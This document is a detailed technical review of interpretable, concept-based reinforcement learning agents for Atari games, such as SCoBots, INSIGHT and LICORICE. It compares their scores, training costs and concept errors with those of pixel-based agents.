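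Bastani and colleagues prove a limit on the loss from copying for a related algorithm, which applies when the student is easier to optimise than a decision tree. Over a game of T steps, the loss is at most about T times the average weighted error in copying the teacher. They describe VIPER itself as a heuristic.

### What happens without the relations?

Delfosse and colleagues tested how much the second stage matters by removing the relations for both the neural networks and the final decision trees, which left the agents with only the properties of individual objects. The networks did noticeably worse in only one of the nine games, Seaquest, while the trees did worse in six.

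Relations add no information to the object list, since the program computes them from that list. As long as the last stage receives the objects' positions, adding distances doesn't help the agent distinguish situations that looked the same before. The best policy based on the concepts is therefore equally good with or without relations, but relations can change how easily a network or a tree represents it.

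A network can easily compute the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball. One unit can give the paddle's y a weight of 1 and the ball's y a weight of −1, and the weighted sum is the distance. This fits an earlier result in *OCAtari*, where Delfosse and colleagues gave networks only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. In eight games, these agents did at least as well as agents trained on pixels.

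A decision tree can test only one number at a time. If the vertical distance between the paddle and the ball is an input, the tree can check whether the paddle is more than 14 pixels below the ball with one test. Without that input, it has to divide the court into horizontal strips by the ball's height and use a different paddle threshold in each. Pong's court is about 160 pixels high, so with 8-pixel strips the tree needs 19 tests to locate the ball's strip and 20 more for the paddle. That makes 39 tests instead of one, and the result can still be off by up to 4 pixels.

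The relations thus make up for a weakness of the readable policy. An agent whose last stage is a neural network could mostly do without them and lose little return, though its explanations would then have to use two separate heights instead of one distance.

The Seaquest result is puzzling. According to the published list of concepts, the guided agent for that game used no relations, so there should have been none to remove. The test may have started from a different list, and with so few training runs, chance may also have played a part.

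### How long does training take?

Relations also take time to compute, and their number grows quickly. Three objects form 3 pairs, but twenty form 190, and each pair can have several relations. The SCoBots program works through them one after another on an ordinary processor. Delfosse and colleagues report these training times, in hours and minutes, for 20 million frames:

| Game | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent | Unguided SCoBot |
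|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 5:42 | 10:55 | 7:41 |
| Kangaroo | 6:01 | 10:43 | 21:21 |
| Seaquest | 8:53 | 10:51 | 25:12 |
| Average of nine games | 7:35 | 10:47 | 12:27 |

On average, guided SCoBots trained about 30 per cent faster than pixel agents, and unguided ones about 15 per cent slower. Even the unguided agent trained faster than the pixel agent in Pong, which has only a few objects, but it took more than twice as long in Seaquest. Delfosse and colleagues point out that running the calculations in parallel on a graphics processor should shorten training.

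These times depend on getting the objects with very little computation. OCAtari's memory reader is on average 50 times faster than its colour-based detector, so an agent that had to find the objects in each image could lose much of the advantage. The times also exclude the time people spent choosing the concepts.

### What does a list of objects leave out?

OCAtari defines objects as small elements that the player can interact with, and treats walls and other fixed scenery as background. This does no harm in Pong because the walls never move, so an agent can learn from experience where the ball will bounce.

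In Ms. Pac-Man, by contrast, where the player collects dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, the list leaves out the walls. It may show that a ghost is 10 pixels to the left, but not whether there is a wall in between, so the ghost could be about to catch the player or have a long way round to go. OCAtari cannot add the walls because the game does not store the maze in the console's working memory.

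An agent could still learn a single fixed maze by associating positions with blocked directions. A tree would need tests on x and y to represent the walls, so it would be long and not very informative. If the maze changed between levels and no concept identified the level, the same positions could require different actions, and the agent would lose return. Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest adding other kinds of concepts, perhaps ones that a path-finding algorithm could use.

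Some agents receive only some of the objects in the scene. The guided agents for Kangaroo and Skiing kept only the two nearest objects of each kind, and those for Freeway and Bowling kept the four nearest. The shorter list speeds up training, but a more distant object cannot affect the action, even if it will soon matter.

The nine games in the SCoBots experiments include sports such as tennis and boxing, where a few moving objects describe most of what a player needs to know. Good scores in these games are evidence that objects and relations suffice for this kind of task. None of the nine is a maze game, so the scores don't show how much return an agent limited to the same description would lose in Ms. Pac-Man.

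## How do the returns compare with those of end-to-end agents on Atari?

On nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as pixel agents trained with the same learning algorithm, number of frames and game version. But those pixel agents were not very good. In three of the nine games, pixel agents trained for longer scored 2 to about 50 times as much as any SCoBot.

### Nine games and 20 million frames

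Delfosse and colleagues trained each kind of agent three times per game, from different random starting points. The pixel agents were convolutional networks, the standard type of network for images. The researchers tested the current policy every 500,000 frames. After 20 million frames, they played 20 new games with the best policy from each run, so each score below is an average over 60 games. The figure after ± is the spread.

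The newer version of the Atari environment is called v5 and the older one v4. All the SCoBots played v5.

| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent, v5 | Pixel agent, v4 | Random | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 ± 615 | 5,043 ± 730 | 2,127 ± 149 | 10,433 ± 2,773 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 ± 41.8 | 137.4 ± 24.1 | 102.2 ± 39.1 | 51.4 ± 18.0 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 ± 2.2 | 69.0 ± 10.9 | 90.3 ± 3.0 | 99.5 ± 1.4 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
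| Freeway | 32.8 ± 0.1 | 32.9 ± 0.7 | 33.6 ± 0.2 | 33.6 ± 0.3 | 0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 ± 1,332 | 4,050 ± 218 | 790 ± 281 | 13,297 ± 1,111 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 ± 1.9 | 17.5 ± 1.8 | 16.4 ± 1.5 | 20.9 ± 0.2 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 ± 273 | 2,411 ± 377 | 837 ± 47 | 1,262 ± 446 | 68.4 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −6,530 ± 3,326 | −23,004 ± 10,333 | −22,983 ± 10,333 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
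| Tennis | 2.4 ± 3.6 | 0.0 ± 0.0 | −0.9 ± 0.1 | −1.2 ± 0.3 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The SCoBot scores probably come from the small neural networks, before VIPER copied them into decision trees. Delfosse and colleagues don't say whether the scores are for networks or trees, but their test procedure chooses among snapshots of a network in training. Several of the scores are also identical, to the last digit, in an early draft of the paper, which used a different method to extract trees. If the scores do come from the networks, they don't reflect any performance lost in converting the agents into readable trees.

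In v5, the unguided SCoBot scored higher than the pixel agent in seven games, lower in Freeway and the same in Skiing. Some of its leads, such as those in Bowling and Pong, are well within the spread, but its lead in Asterix is not. On this comparison, "on par" if anything understates the SCoBot's performance.

In v4, the unguided SCoBot outscored the pixel agent only in Bowling and Tennis. In Kangaroo, it scored about a fifth as much.

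On Skiing, all three unguided agents scored worse than random play, with almost exactly the same average and spread. The most likely explanation is that they fell into the same few fixed behaviours, such as always steering one way. If so, the Skiing scores can't be used to compare pixel-based and concept-based agents.

### The same scores on a human scale

Converted to human-normalised scores, where random play is 0 and the human reference is 100, the results are:

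| Game | SCoBot | Guided SCoBot | Pixel agent, v5 | Pixel agent, v4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 59 | 58 | 23 | 123 |
| Bowling | 61 | 83 | 57 | 21 |
| Boxing | 2,310 | 1,640 | 2,148 | 2,367 |
| Freeway | 111 | 111 | 114 | 114 |
| Kangaroo | 91 | 134 | 25 | 444 |
| Pong | 107 | 108 | 105 | 118 |
| Seaquest | 5 | 12 | 4 | 6 |
| Skiing | −46 | 83 | −46 | −46 |
| Tennis | 169 | 154 | 148 | 146 |
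| Median | 91 | 108 | 57 | 118 |

Both kinds of SCoBot have a higher median score than the v5 pixel agents but a lower one than the v4 pixel agents. Guided SCoBots have a lower mean than the v5 pixel agents (265 versus 286), even though they scored higher in seven of the nine games. Boxing alone causes this reversal, because each punch in that game is worth so many normalised points.

A normalised score above 100 doesn't always mean good play, either. In Tennis, the guided SCoBot scores exactly zero with no spread, which normalises to 154 because the human reference player loses by eight points. An agent that really contested its matches would be unlikely to finish level every time, so this one has most likely learned to stall.

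The SCoBots and the pixel agents are level in Seaquest mainly in that both play it poorly. No agent in the table gets more than 12 per cent of the way from random play to the human score.

### Why the version matters so much

The same pixel algorithm scored 790 in Kangaroo in v5 and 13,297 in v4. Several settings changed along with the version.

One is the deliberate, random repetition of the agent's previous action in v5. Without it, an Atari game responds to the same moves in the same way every time, so an agent can do well by memorising a sequence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) tested the same trained agents with and without repeated actions. Repeated actions lowered the pixel agent's score from 21 to 16.9 in Pong and from 290 to 148 in Breakout, but hardly changed it in River Raid. They could therefore explain the whole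 gap between 16.4 and 20.9 in the Pong row above.

The v5 settings are unlikely to explain the gap in returns on Kangaroo. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) trained a pixel agent with PPO in v5, including repeated actions, and it scored 13,525. It trained for 200 million frames instead of 20 million, but the v4 agent scored almost as high with 20 million.

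A more likely explanation is reward clipping, which replaces every reward with −1, 0 or +1 during training. Delfosse and colleagues clipped rewards for the v4 agents but not for the SCoBots or the v5 pixel agents. They otherwise kept PPO settings that Schulman and colleagues had used with clipped rewards.

Clipping makes little difference in games that mostly award one point at a time, such as Pong, Freeway and Tennis. The v5 pixel agent fell furthest behind in Asterix and Kangaroo, which award points in fifties or hundreds. In Bowling it scored higher, with 102 points in v5 and 51 in v4. This is also consistent with the effect of clipping, because a clipped agent gains as much from knocking down one pin as from knocking down ten.

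Large rewards also cause large errors in an agent's estimates of future reward. In the pixel agent, correcting those errors changes convolutional layers that the policy also uses. A SCoBot's policy has its own small network, so unclipped rewards may have disrupted it less. If so, the SCoBots' biggest wins came in the games where the training set-up put the pixel agent at the greatest disadvantage.

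The training setups also differed in smaller ways. Agents pick an action once every few frames and hold it in between. Delfosse and colleagues report an interval of five frames in v5 and four in v4, so the v5 agents had slightly fewer chances to react. But Blüml and colleagues used four frames in v5, so the version label alone doesn't determine the interval. The SCoBots also began with a learning rate of 0.001, four times that of the pixel agents.

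It isn't entirely clear how much information about motion the pixel agents received. Delfosse and colleagues describe them as receiving four frames at a time, but also write, when discussing the v4 runs, that they did not stack frames. The SCoBots had each object's previous position except where the researchers removed it.

Neither pixel column therefore gives a fair comparison with the SCoBots. The v5 pixel agents played the same version of the game as the SCoBots but probably trained under settings that didn't suit them, while the v4 agents had better settings and an easier game. A fairer test would run both pixel agents and SCoBots in v5 and tune the training of each separately.

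The v5 baseline does look sound in some games. In Blüml and colleagues' study of masking, pixel agents trained for 40 million frames with repeated actions switched on scored 16.9 in Pong, 93.1 in Boxing and 31.4 in Freeway. The baseline in the SCoBots comparison scored 16.4, 90.3 and 33.6. So by matching the baseline in these three games, SCoBots match a normally trained PPO agent.

### What the guided agents had that the others lacked

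For the guided SCoBots, the researchers removed concepts and, in some games, added rewards of their own. The pixel agents got no such help, so a guided agent's lead may come from the help rather than the concepts.

In Skiing, a pixel agent trained with extra rewards outscored the guided SCoBot. Rewarding the SCoBot for approaching the gates and for speed improved its score from −23,004 to −6,530, which is 83 on the human scale. Blüml and colleagues rewarded a pixel agent for its orientation, its speed and any change in the game's score. It reached −3,204 under the original scoring rules, better than the human reference of −4,336.

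That result shows that a pixel agent can learn Skiing once the reward makes sense. It doesn't prove that pixels are better for the game, because the pixel agent had twice as many frames and no repeated actions in its test.

In Boxing, guidance lowered the score. The unguided SCoBot scored 97.1, above the v5 pixel agent's 90.3, but the guided one scored only 69.0. The concepts that Delfosse and colleagues removed may explain the drop. Boxing is the only one of the nine games in which they removed the objects' previous positions, and they removed speed and velocity too. The guided agent could tell where its opponent was but not whether the opponent was approaching or backing away, which may well call for different moves. The 28-point loss is probably the clearest example in the table of a missing concept reducing an agent's return.

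Kangaroo scores are harder to interpret. The guided agent's 4,050 is far above the v5 pixel agent's 790 and far below the v4 agent's 13,297. But an agent can score more by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys than by pursuing the game's goal of climbing up to rescue the baby kangaroo. The researchers rewarded the guided agent for climbing, which may explain part of its shortfall against the v4 agent.

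### How far ahead are better pixel agents?

Twenty million frames is little training for an Atari agent. Blüml and colleagues tested six kinds of pixel agent, each trained on 200 million frames, and used v5 with repeated actions. Seven of their games also appear in the SCoBots comparison. In the table, "best SCoBot" means the higher of the guided and unguided scores.

| Game | Best SCoBot, 20 million frames | PPO from pixels, 200 million frames | Best of the six pixel agents |
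|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 8,588 | 10,212 |
| Bowling | 137 | 67 | 67 |
| Boxing | 97 | 99 | 99 |
| Freeway | 33 | 31 | 34 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 13,525 | 14,269 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 18 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,836 | about 123,600 |

Both kinds of agent score close to the maximum in Boxing, Freeway and Pong, so their scores can't differ much in these games. The best pixel agent scores twice as much as the best SCoBot in Asterix and three and a half times as much in Kangaroo. In Bowling, the SCoBot scores twice as much as the pixel agent, although the SCoBot's scores varied a great deal between runs.

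The Seaquest gap has more to do with the learning algorithm than with the amount of training. PPO scored only 1,836 after 200 million frames, less than the guided SCoBot. The score of 123,600 came from C51, an algorithm that learns the whole distribution of possible returns instead of just the average. The confidence interval for that score is wide, from about 39,000 to 223,000, but even its lower end is 16 times the guided SCoBot's score and nearly twice the human score.

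These six are not the strongest Atari agents either. Most are well-known algorithms from 2015 to 2020, which Blüml and colleagues chose because trained copies were publicly available. As they note, pixel agents had surpassed human scores in all the standard Atari games by 2020. The first to do so, Agent57, needed nearly 80 billion frames, about 4,000 times as many as the SCoBots were trained on. In 2022, a successor, MEME, cut that to about 390 million.

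So the results show that SCoBots match a modest baseline at a small training budget. They don't show that SCoBots match the best agents, or that concepts are what limits them. Testing whether concepts are the limit would require training a SCoBot with, for example, C51 for 200 million frames. If it still scored a few thousand in Seaquest, the list of concepts would be the most likely cause.

### Does the result hold in other games?

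Blüml and colleagues, from the same laboratory as SCoBots, made a broader comparison in their masking study. They trained PPO agents for 40 million frames on several descriptions of the same games. One agent received ordinary pixels, and another received a list of objects from OCAtari with their positions and sizes in the last two frames, much like a SCoBot without relations.

A third agent received "planes", which are black-and-white pictures, one for each class of object. Each picture has a filled rectangle wherever an object of that class appears. In Ms. Pac-Man, for instance, one picture would show only the ghosts. The scores below are from tests without repeated actions.

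| Game | Pixels | List of objects | Planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 565 | 199 | 526 |
| Bowling | 67 | 62 | 63 |
| Boxing | 96 | 100 | 99 |
| Breakout | 290 | 49 | 380 |
| Freeway | 32 | 30 | 33 |
| Frostbite | 47 | 63 | 49 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,174 | 1,697 | 7,188 |
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| River Raid | 7,849 | 3,934 | 7,954 |
| Space Invaders | 543 | 378 | 988 |

The agent that used a list of objects scored about as well as the pixel agent in Bowling, Boxing, Freeway and Pong. All three agents scored poorly in Frostbite. In the other five games, the object-list agent scored between 30 and 83 per cent lower than the pixel agent.

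The SCoBots set of nine includes all four of the close games and none of the five bad ones. Delfosse and colleagues may simply have chosen games that suit object-based descriptions, but a different nine could have produced a much less favourable headline result.

Missing information, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man or the riverbanks in River Raid, probably doesn't explain the list agent's results. The planes leave those out too, and the agent using them did better than the pixel agent in both games. The rectangles in the planes show little that can't be worked out from the objects' positions and sizes, although the planes agent saw four frames instead of two.

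Blüml and colleagues attribute the lower returns to excessive compression, which they think makes it hard for the agent to model how objects relate in space. Of the two parts of the shortfall described earlier, the difficulty of learning a good policy from the list seems to be the larger. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole screen, so it can detect that a ghost is next to the player wherever they are, while an ordinary network that reads a list of coordinates has to learn to do this from scratch.

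Relations such as distance might close some of that gap, since computing them in advance does part of this work, but Blüml and colleagues didn't test them. An agent that uses the planes is still not fully readable, because the convolutional network that processes them is as opaque as any other.

The good scores in Ms. Pac-Man also depend on the maze staying the same. On the second level, which has a different maze, the trained planes agent's score dropped from 7,188 to 264 and the pixel agent's from 3,174 to 168, apparently because both had memorized the first maze.

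### An independent test with learned objects

Researchers in Beijing took a different approach. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations*, built an agent called INSIGHT, which finds the objects in the image itself and uses rewards to improve how it does so. Training has four stages:

1. An ordinary pixel agent trains for 10 million steps, and the researchers save 10,000 frames of its play.
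2. Two existing vision models outline the objects in those frames and follow them from one frame to the next.
3. A smaller vision network learns from the outlines to predict whether each object is present, where it is and how large it is.
4. Reinforcement learning trains this vision network further, along with two policies. One is a neural network that plays the game using the vision network's internal features. The other is a set of equations that receives only the objects' coordinates and learns to copy the first.

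The finished agent acts through the equations, which add, multiply, square and cube coordinates. This makes INSIGHT close to a concept bottleneck policy. The main difference is that nobody names the objects in advance, so a user (or a language model) has to work out afterwards which coordinate belongs to the ball.

Luo and colleagues compared INSIGHT with two pixel agents, one with the same architecture but no training on the object outlines, and one from CleanRL, a public library of standard implementations. They also tested a neural network that chose actions from the predicted coordinates alone, without copying another policy. Each agent trained with reinforcement learning for 10 million steps, with three runs per game.

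| Game | INSIGHT | Pixel agent, same architecture | Pixel agent, CleanRL | Network using coordinates only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.9 | 20.4 | 20.7 | 19.8 |
| BeamRider | 3,828 | 3,868 | 2,271 | 1,614 |
| Enduro | 844 | 677 | 1,007 | 934 |
| Q*bert | 16,979 | 17,879 | 16,620 | 13,269 |
| Space Invaders | 1,233 | 1,185 | 1,023 | 718 |
| Seaquest | 2,666 | 1,805 | 1,841 | 1,411 |
| Breakout | 410 | 260 | 388 | 357 |
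| Freeway | 32.7 | 28.7 | 32.2 | 32.4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,043 | 2,737 | 2,237 | 2,257 |

INSIGHT scored higher than the matching pixel agent in seven of the nine games and was close behind in the other two. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between runs. In Breakout, for example, the matching pixel agent scored 260 with a spread of 184, and the CleanRL agent's 388 is a more reliable comparison. Even so, INSIGHT did not clearly lose to either pixel agent in any game.

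This is stronger evidence for parity than the SCoBots table because the agent had to find its objects in the image, and the games include Breakout, Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man, where using the plain list of objects gave poor results. Earlier readable agents often did very badly at such games. In tests by Luo and colleagues, NUDGE, which plays by logical rules and receives the true object positions, scored 3.4 in Breakout.

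The last column of the table helps explain INSIGHT's success. The network that learned directly from coordinates did worse than the matching pixel agent in six games, and in BeamRider it scored less than half as much. INSIGHT's equations also take only coordinates as input, yet they beat that network in eight of the nine games. Their advantage is that they were copied from a policy that could explore the game with richer information. VIPER has the same advantage when it copies a neural network into a tree.

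Refining the vision network with rewards also helped. When Luo and colleagues froze it before reinforcement learning began, scores fell in all five games they examined most closely. In Pong, refinement reduced the average error in the object positions that the equations used from 3.1 to 1.3 per cent of the screen.

But in Breakout the error rose from 2.5 to 5.4 per cent, and in Freeway it was still about 15 per cent when INSIGHT was playing almost perfectly. Perhaps precise positions don't matter much in Freeway, or the automatic outlines used as the correct answers were unreliable. Other information may also have leaked into the coordinates, which would make the equations less readable than they look.

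INSIGHT also needs a trained pixel agent first, which doubles the 10 million training steps if that agent's steps are included. Its baselines were again PPO agents with short training. Its Seaquest score of 2,666 is the highest of any concept-based agent discussed here, but is about 13 per cent of the human score and 2 per cent of what C51 reached from pixels.

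## What is lost when the agent must learn its concepts from pixels?

In most of the SCoBots experiments, the agents read object positions from the game's memory. An agent that works from a camera has to predict its concepts from images, and a wrong prediction can make it choose the wrong action.

The amount of return an agent loses seems to depend mainly on the labels its concept predictor learns from. In five small tasks, agents whose predictors learned from a few thousand correct labels or fewer lost almost nothing compared with agents that received the true concepts. When the labels came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model that answers questions about images, agents lost most of their return in three of the five tasks. In Boxing, an agent that used an object detector trained without labels lost 30 per cent of its score.

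### Adding mistakes on purpose

Delfosse and colleagues simulated an imperfect detector by corrupting the object lists from OCAtari. Each object had a 5 per cent chance of going missing, and the positions of the rest shifted at random, with a standard deviation of 3 pixels along each axis. They took these figures from an earlier detector's performance. SCoBots learned about as well from the corrupted lists as from the originals in eight of the nine games, and did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo.

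An error of three pixels is small in Pong, where the paddle is 16 pixels high. It matters more for motion, because velocity is the difference between two positions. If the two position errors are independent, the velocity error has a standard deviation of 3√2, or about 4.2 pixels per step. For a ball moving 10 pixels per step along each axis, that is over 40 per cent of the true velocity along that axis. But a Pong player mostly needs the ball's direction, and at that speed the agent would still get the direction along an axis right about 99 times in 100.

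Missing objects may explain the result in Kangaroo. With three objects on the screen, the agent's list omits at least one in about 14 per cent of frames. With twenty, it omits at least one in about 64 per cent, so in a crowded game the list is usually incomplete. Seaquest is crowded too, but its agents already scored so poorly that their scores could not drop much further.

The simulated errors were milder than a real detector's would be. A random error in one frame usually disappears by the next, but a detector that can't distinguish the ball from a line on the court will miss the ball every time it reaches that line. Delfosse and colleagues also tested only the neural networks, not the decision trees, where a small error near a threshold can change the action.

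### A detector trained without labels

*Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) presents a SCoBot that finds the objects itself using SPACE+MOC, a detector that combines two earlier methods.

SPACE is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. The code has one part for the background and one for each object. Each object's part records whether the object is present, where it is and what it looks like. The network can rebuild the image well only if it finds the objects. MOC adds two training signals. One uses motion, since anything that moves against a still background is probably an object. The other encourages the network to give the same object a similar code in successive frames.

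The rest of the agent works as follows:

1. A clustering algorithm sorts the objects into classes by their codes. The clusters have no names, so the researchers used some labels from OCAtari to name them.
2. A tracker matches each object to the nearest one in the previous frame, which provides the earlier position for calculating speed.
3. The usual SCoBots functions compute the relations.
4. PPO trains a small network to choose actions from the relations, using 10 million frames.
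5. An algorithm called ECLAIRE converts the network into if-then rules, such as "if the ball is more than 14 pixels above the paddle and moving right, move up".

Grandien and colleagues also trained agents with the true objects, which shows how many points each stage loses. These are the results for networks with two hidden layers. "Pruned" agents received only the concepts that people considered relevant to the game.

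| Objects | Action chosen by | Boxing, all concepts | Boxing, pruned | Pong, all concepts | Pong, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Network | 93.0 | 78.8 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| True | Rules | 91.2 | 67.2 | 4.8 | 15.0 |
| Learned | Network | 65.0 | 39.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Learned | Rules | 51.8 | 37.8 | −7.6 | 14.4 |

The pixel agents of Delfosse and colleagues scored 90.3 in Boxing and 16.4 in Pong, after twice as much training.

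In Boxing with all concepts, the learned detector lowered the score by 28 points and the rules lowered it by another 13. The rules lowered it by only about 2 points when the objects were correct, so most of the 13-point drop came from combining the rules with imperfect detection.

In Pong, by contrast, the detector lowered the networks' scores by between half a point and two points, while the rules lowered the score by 12.6 points with the full set of concepts, even with the true objects. Pruning the concepts reduced this loss a great deal, perhaps because it left fewer irrelevant numbers for the rules to test.

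The best complete agents scored 51.8 in Boxing, 38.5 points below the pixel agent, and 14.4 in Pong, only two points below. But the Pong score is the best of four configurations. The other three, which used all concepts, a smaller network or both, lost on average. Each score comes from a single training run and five test games, so another run might give quite different results.

### Why did Boxing suffer more?

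The detector was more accurate in Boxing than in Pong, where it often missed the ball. Grandien and colleagues conclude that it is too inaccurate for competitive play in Boxing, but they don't explain why the agent lost more points there than in Pong.

The tracker is one possible cause. The researchers measured the detector's accuracy without the tracker, which they note can fail badly when objects overlap for several frames. In Pong, the ball touches a paddle only briefly, but boxers spend much of the match right next to each other. If the tracker mixes them up, the agent gets the wrong speeds and directions. Boxing may also need more precise positions, because a punch lands only at the right distance.

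If the detector doesn't find an object, the program sets every relation involving it to zero. The agent then has no direct way to tell a missing opponent from one at distance zero.

ECLAIRE learned its rules from 50,000 states that the network visited while taking a random action a quarter of the time. The rules never chose actions while these examples were collected, so the examples may not cover the situations that the rules' own mistakes lead to. VIPER reduces this problem by letting the tree choose actions during data collection.

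Despite the lost points, the policy is not very readable. Grandien and colleagues acknowledge that the rule sets are large, many rules have long conditions, and several can apply at once while recommending different actions. The agent then follows the rule with the highest confidence.

*Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) also combines concepts with distillation. Copying a trained policy helped the equations in INSIGHT, but the Pong results show that it can lose more points than the detector does.

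### How LICORICE learns from few labels

Labels give the predictor a much clearer target than image reconstruction does, but joint training needs millions of them. LICORICE (Ye et al.) reduces the number by carefully choosing which states to label.

One label here means the correct values of all the concepts in one state. In Pong, LICORICE uses 5,000 labels over five rounds. Each round works like this:

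1. The current policy plays, and the program keeps each state with a probability of 10 per cent until it has 4,000 candidates.
2. Five separate networks learn to predict concepts from the labels collected so far.
3. The program requests labels for the 200 candidates on which the five networks disagree most. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until it has 1,000 new labels.
4. The policy's own concept predictor, g, trains on all the labels so far and is then frozen.
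5. PPO trains the action part, f, on g's predictions. The improved policy plays in the next round.

Alternating between learning concepts and learning actions keeps the labels relevant as the agent improves. When Ye and colleagues used all the labels in a single round, the return in CartPole fell to 53 per cent of the reference.

Keeping only one state in ten prevents the program from labelling long runs of nearly identical frames. Without this step, the return in DoorKey, a MiniGrid task, fell from 99 to 78 per cent.

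Disagreement among the five networks helps to find the states where a label would improve the predictor most. If three networks predict that the ball is at height 80, one predicts 81 and one predicts 84, the disagreement is 2/5, the share that differ from the most common answer. If all five agree, a label would probably add little. For continuous concepts, such as the angle of the pole, the program measures disagreement by the variance of the predictions.

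Without this selection, the return in DynamicObstacles, where the agent must avoid two moving balls, fell to 58 per cent. The runs varied enormously, but the measured concept error was still zero to two decimal places. Either rare concept errors greatly reduced the return or some runs failed to learn a good policy, and average concept accuracy would not show which.

PPO also needs estimates of future reward during training, and LICORICE makes these from the image features instead of the concepts. Ye and colleagues were concerned that the concepts might leave out information needed for the estimates. The bottleneck remains intact because the estimates are not used to choose actions after training.

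### How much return did LICORICE lose?

Ye and colleagues trained each agent five times and tested it on 100 episodes. They compared LICORICE with joint training that had unlimited labels, and with three simpler methods that used the same number of labels as LICORICE. One labelled the first states the agent encountered, one labelled random states, and one chose states by disagreement between networks but used all its labels at the start.

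| Task | Concepts per state | Labels, LICORICE | Labels, joint training | Return, LICORICE | Return, best simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 500 | 4 million | 100% | 36% |
| DoorKey | 12 | 300 | 4 million | 99% | 89% |
| DynamicObstacles | 11 | 300 | 1 million | 99% | 99% |
| Boxing | 8 | 3,000 | 15 million | 100% | 96% |
| Pong | 7 | 5,000 | 10 million | 100% | 98% |

The returns are percentages of what PPO achieved with ground-truth concepts. For Pong, they are measured from −21, the worst possible score. Joint training reached 97 to 100 per cent in every task, so LICORICE matched it with roughly 2,000 to 13,000 times fewer labels.

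That reduction in labelling could determine whether anyone can train such an agent. If a person took half a minute to label each state, 5,000 labels would take about 42 hours and 10 million would take over 83,000 hours. The labels in these experiments came from the games' code or memory rather than from people, so they contained almost none of the mistakes a tired person would make.

Some of the concepts would also be hard for a person to label. In Pong, they include the paddle's acceleration and its "jerk" (the rate at which the acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values. A person would need several frames to work these out.

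Ye and colleagues increased the number of labels in each task until LICORICE reached 99 per cent of the reference, so the returns of 99 and 100 per cent are less surprising than they look. The main finding is that LICORICE needed few labels to reach that level.

As before, "no cost to performance" means no cost relative to an agent that receives the true concepts. In CartPole and Pong, that agent already gets the highest possible score, so no pixel agent could do better, but in Boxing, pixel agents have scored higher.

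Results on Boxing also suggest that labels help. The learned detector of Grandien and colleagues lowered the score from 93 to 65, while LICORICE matched its reference with 3,000 labels. The two studies used different training set-ups and concepts, so the size of the difference isn't reliable. Still, an agent seems able to learn good enough concepts for Boxing from images if someone supplies correct labels.

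### How can an agent play Pong with mostly wrong concepts?

With 1,000 labels, the LICORICE agent in Pong earned 99 per cent of the reference return, a score of about 20.6, even though 65 per cent of its concept values were wrong. The error fell to 43 per cent with 3,000 labels and 24 per cent with 5,000, while the return hardly changed.

This could mean that the named concepts do not drive the agent's actions. The policy might have learned to use the predictions as a code, moving up when the prediction is "ball at height 120" for reasons unrelated to the ball's height. Anyone reading the agent's concepts would then get a false explanation of what it was doing.

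A simpler explanation is that most of the errors are tiny. In Pong, Ye and colleagues counted a prediction as correct only if it matched exactly. Predicting a ball height of 81 instead of 80 counted as a mistake, although it would rarely change where the paddle should go. In Boxing, they accepted any prediction within 5 pixels, and the error with 1,000 labels was only 11 per cent.

Some errors may also be harmless because the agent doesn't need the concept. It can probably play Pong without knowing the paddle's jerk, for example. But this can't be the whole explanation, because even if the paddle's velocity, acceleration and jerk were always wrong, the other four concepts would need an average error of about 39 per cent for the overall error to reach 65 per cent.

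The other Pong results support the idea that the errors are mostly small:

| How the agent got its labels | Labels | Concept error | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| LICORICE, correct labels | 1,000 | 65% | 99% |
| First states encountered, correct labels | 1,000 | 74% | 91% |
| Random states, correct labels | 1,000 | 73% | 74% |
| LICORICE, labels from GPT-4o | 5,000 | 71% | 13% |

In the last three rows, the error rates are nearly the same but the returns range from 13 to 91 per cent. The share of inexact predictions is evidently a poor predictor of how well an agent will play. GPT-4o's mistakes were probably much larger, or more consistently misleading.

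Raman and colleagues provide indirect support, since their networks predicted the yes-or-no concepts for Pong from images with at least 95 per cent accuracy. A one-pixel error changes a yes-or-no answer only when the object is very close to the threshold.

LICORICE's training method also makes a hidden code less likely. The predictor g learns only from the concept labels, so the reward can't train it to encode other information. In Pong, f receives only the most likely value of each concept, so extra information can't leak through the probabilities.

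A hidden code is still possible, though. Suppose g always places the ball 20 pixels too low when it is near the top of the screen. Since f trains on g's predictions, f can learn to correct for the error. The agent would play well, but anyone reading its concepts would get the ball's position wrong.

The easiest way to settle the question would be to report the size of the errors for each concept, or to apply the 5-pixel allowance from Boxing. If that allowance reduced the error from 65 per cent to a few per cent, near misses would explain most of the error.

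Another test would replace the predicted concepts with their true values during play, as Grupen did with multi-agent policies. If the prediction errors are small or irrelevant, the return should stay near 99 per cent. A large drop would mean the policy had adapted to the prediction errors. Ye and colleagues corrected concepts during play in the other four tasks, but not in Pong.

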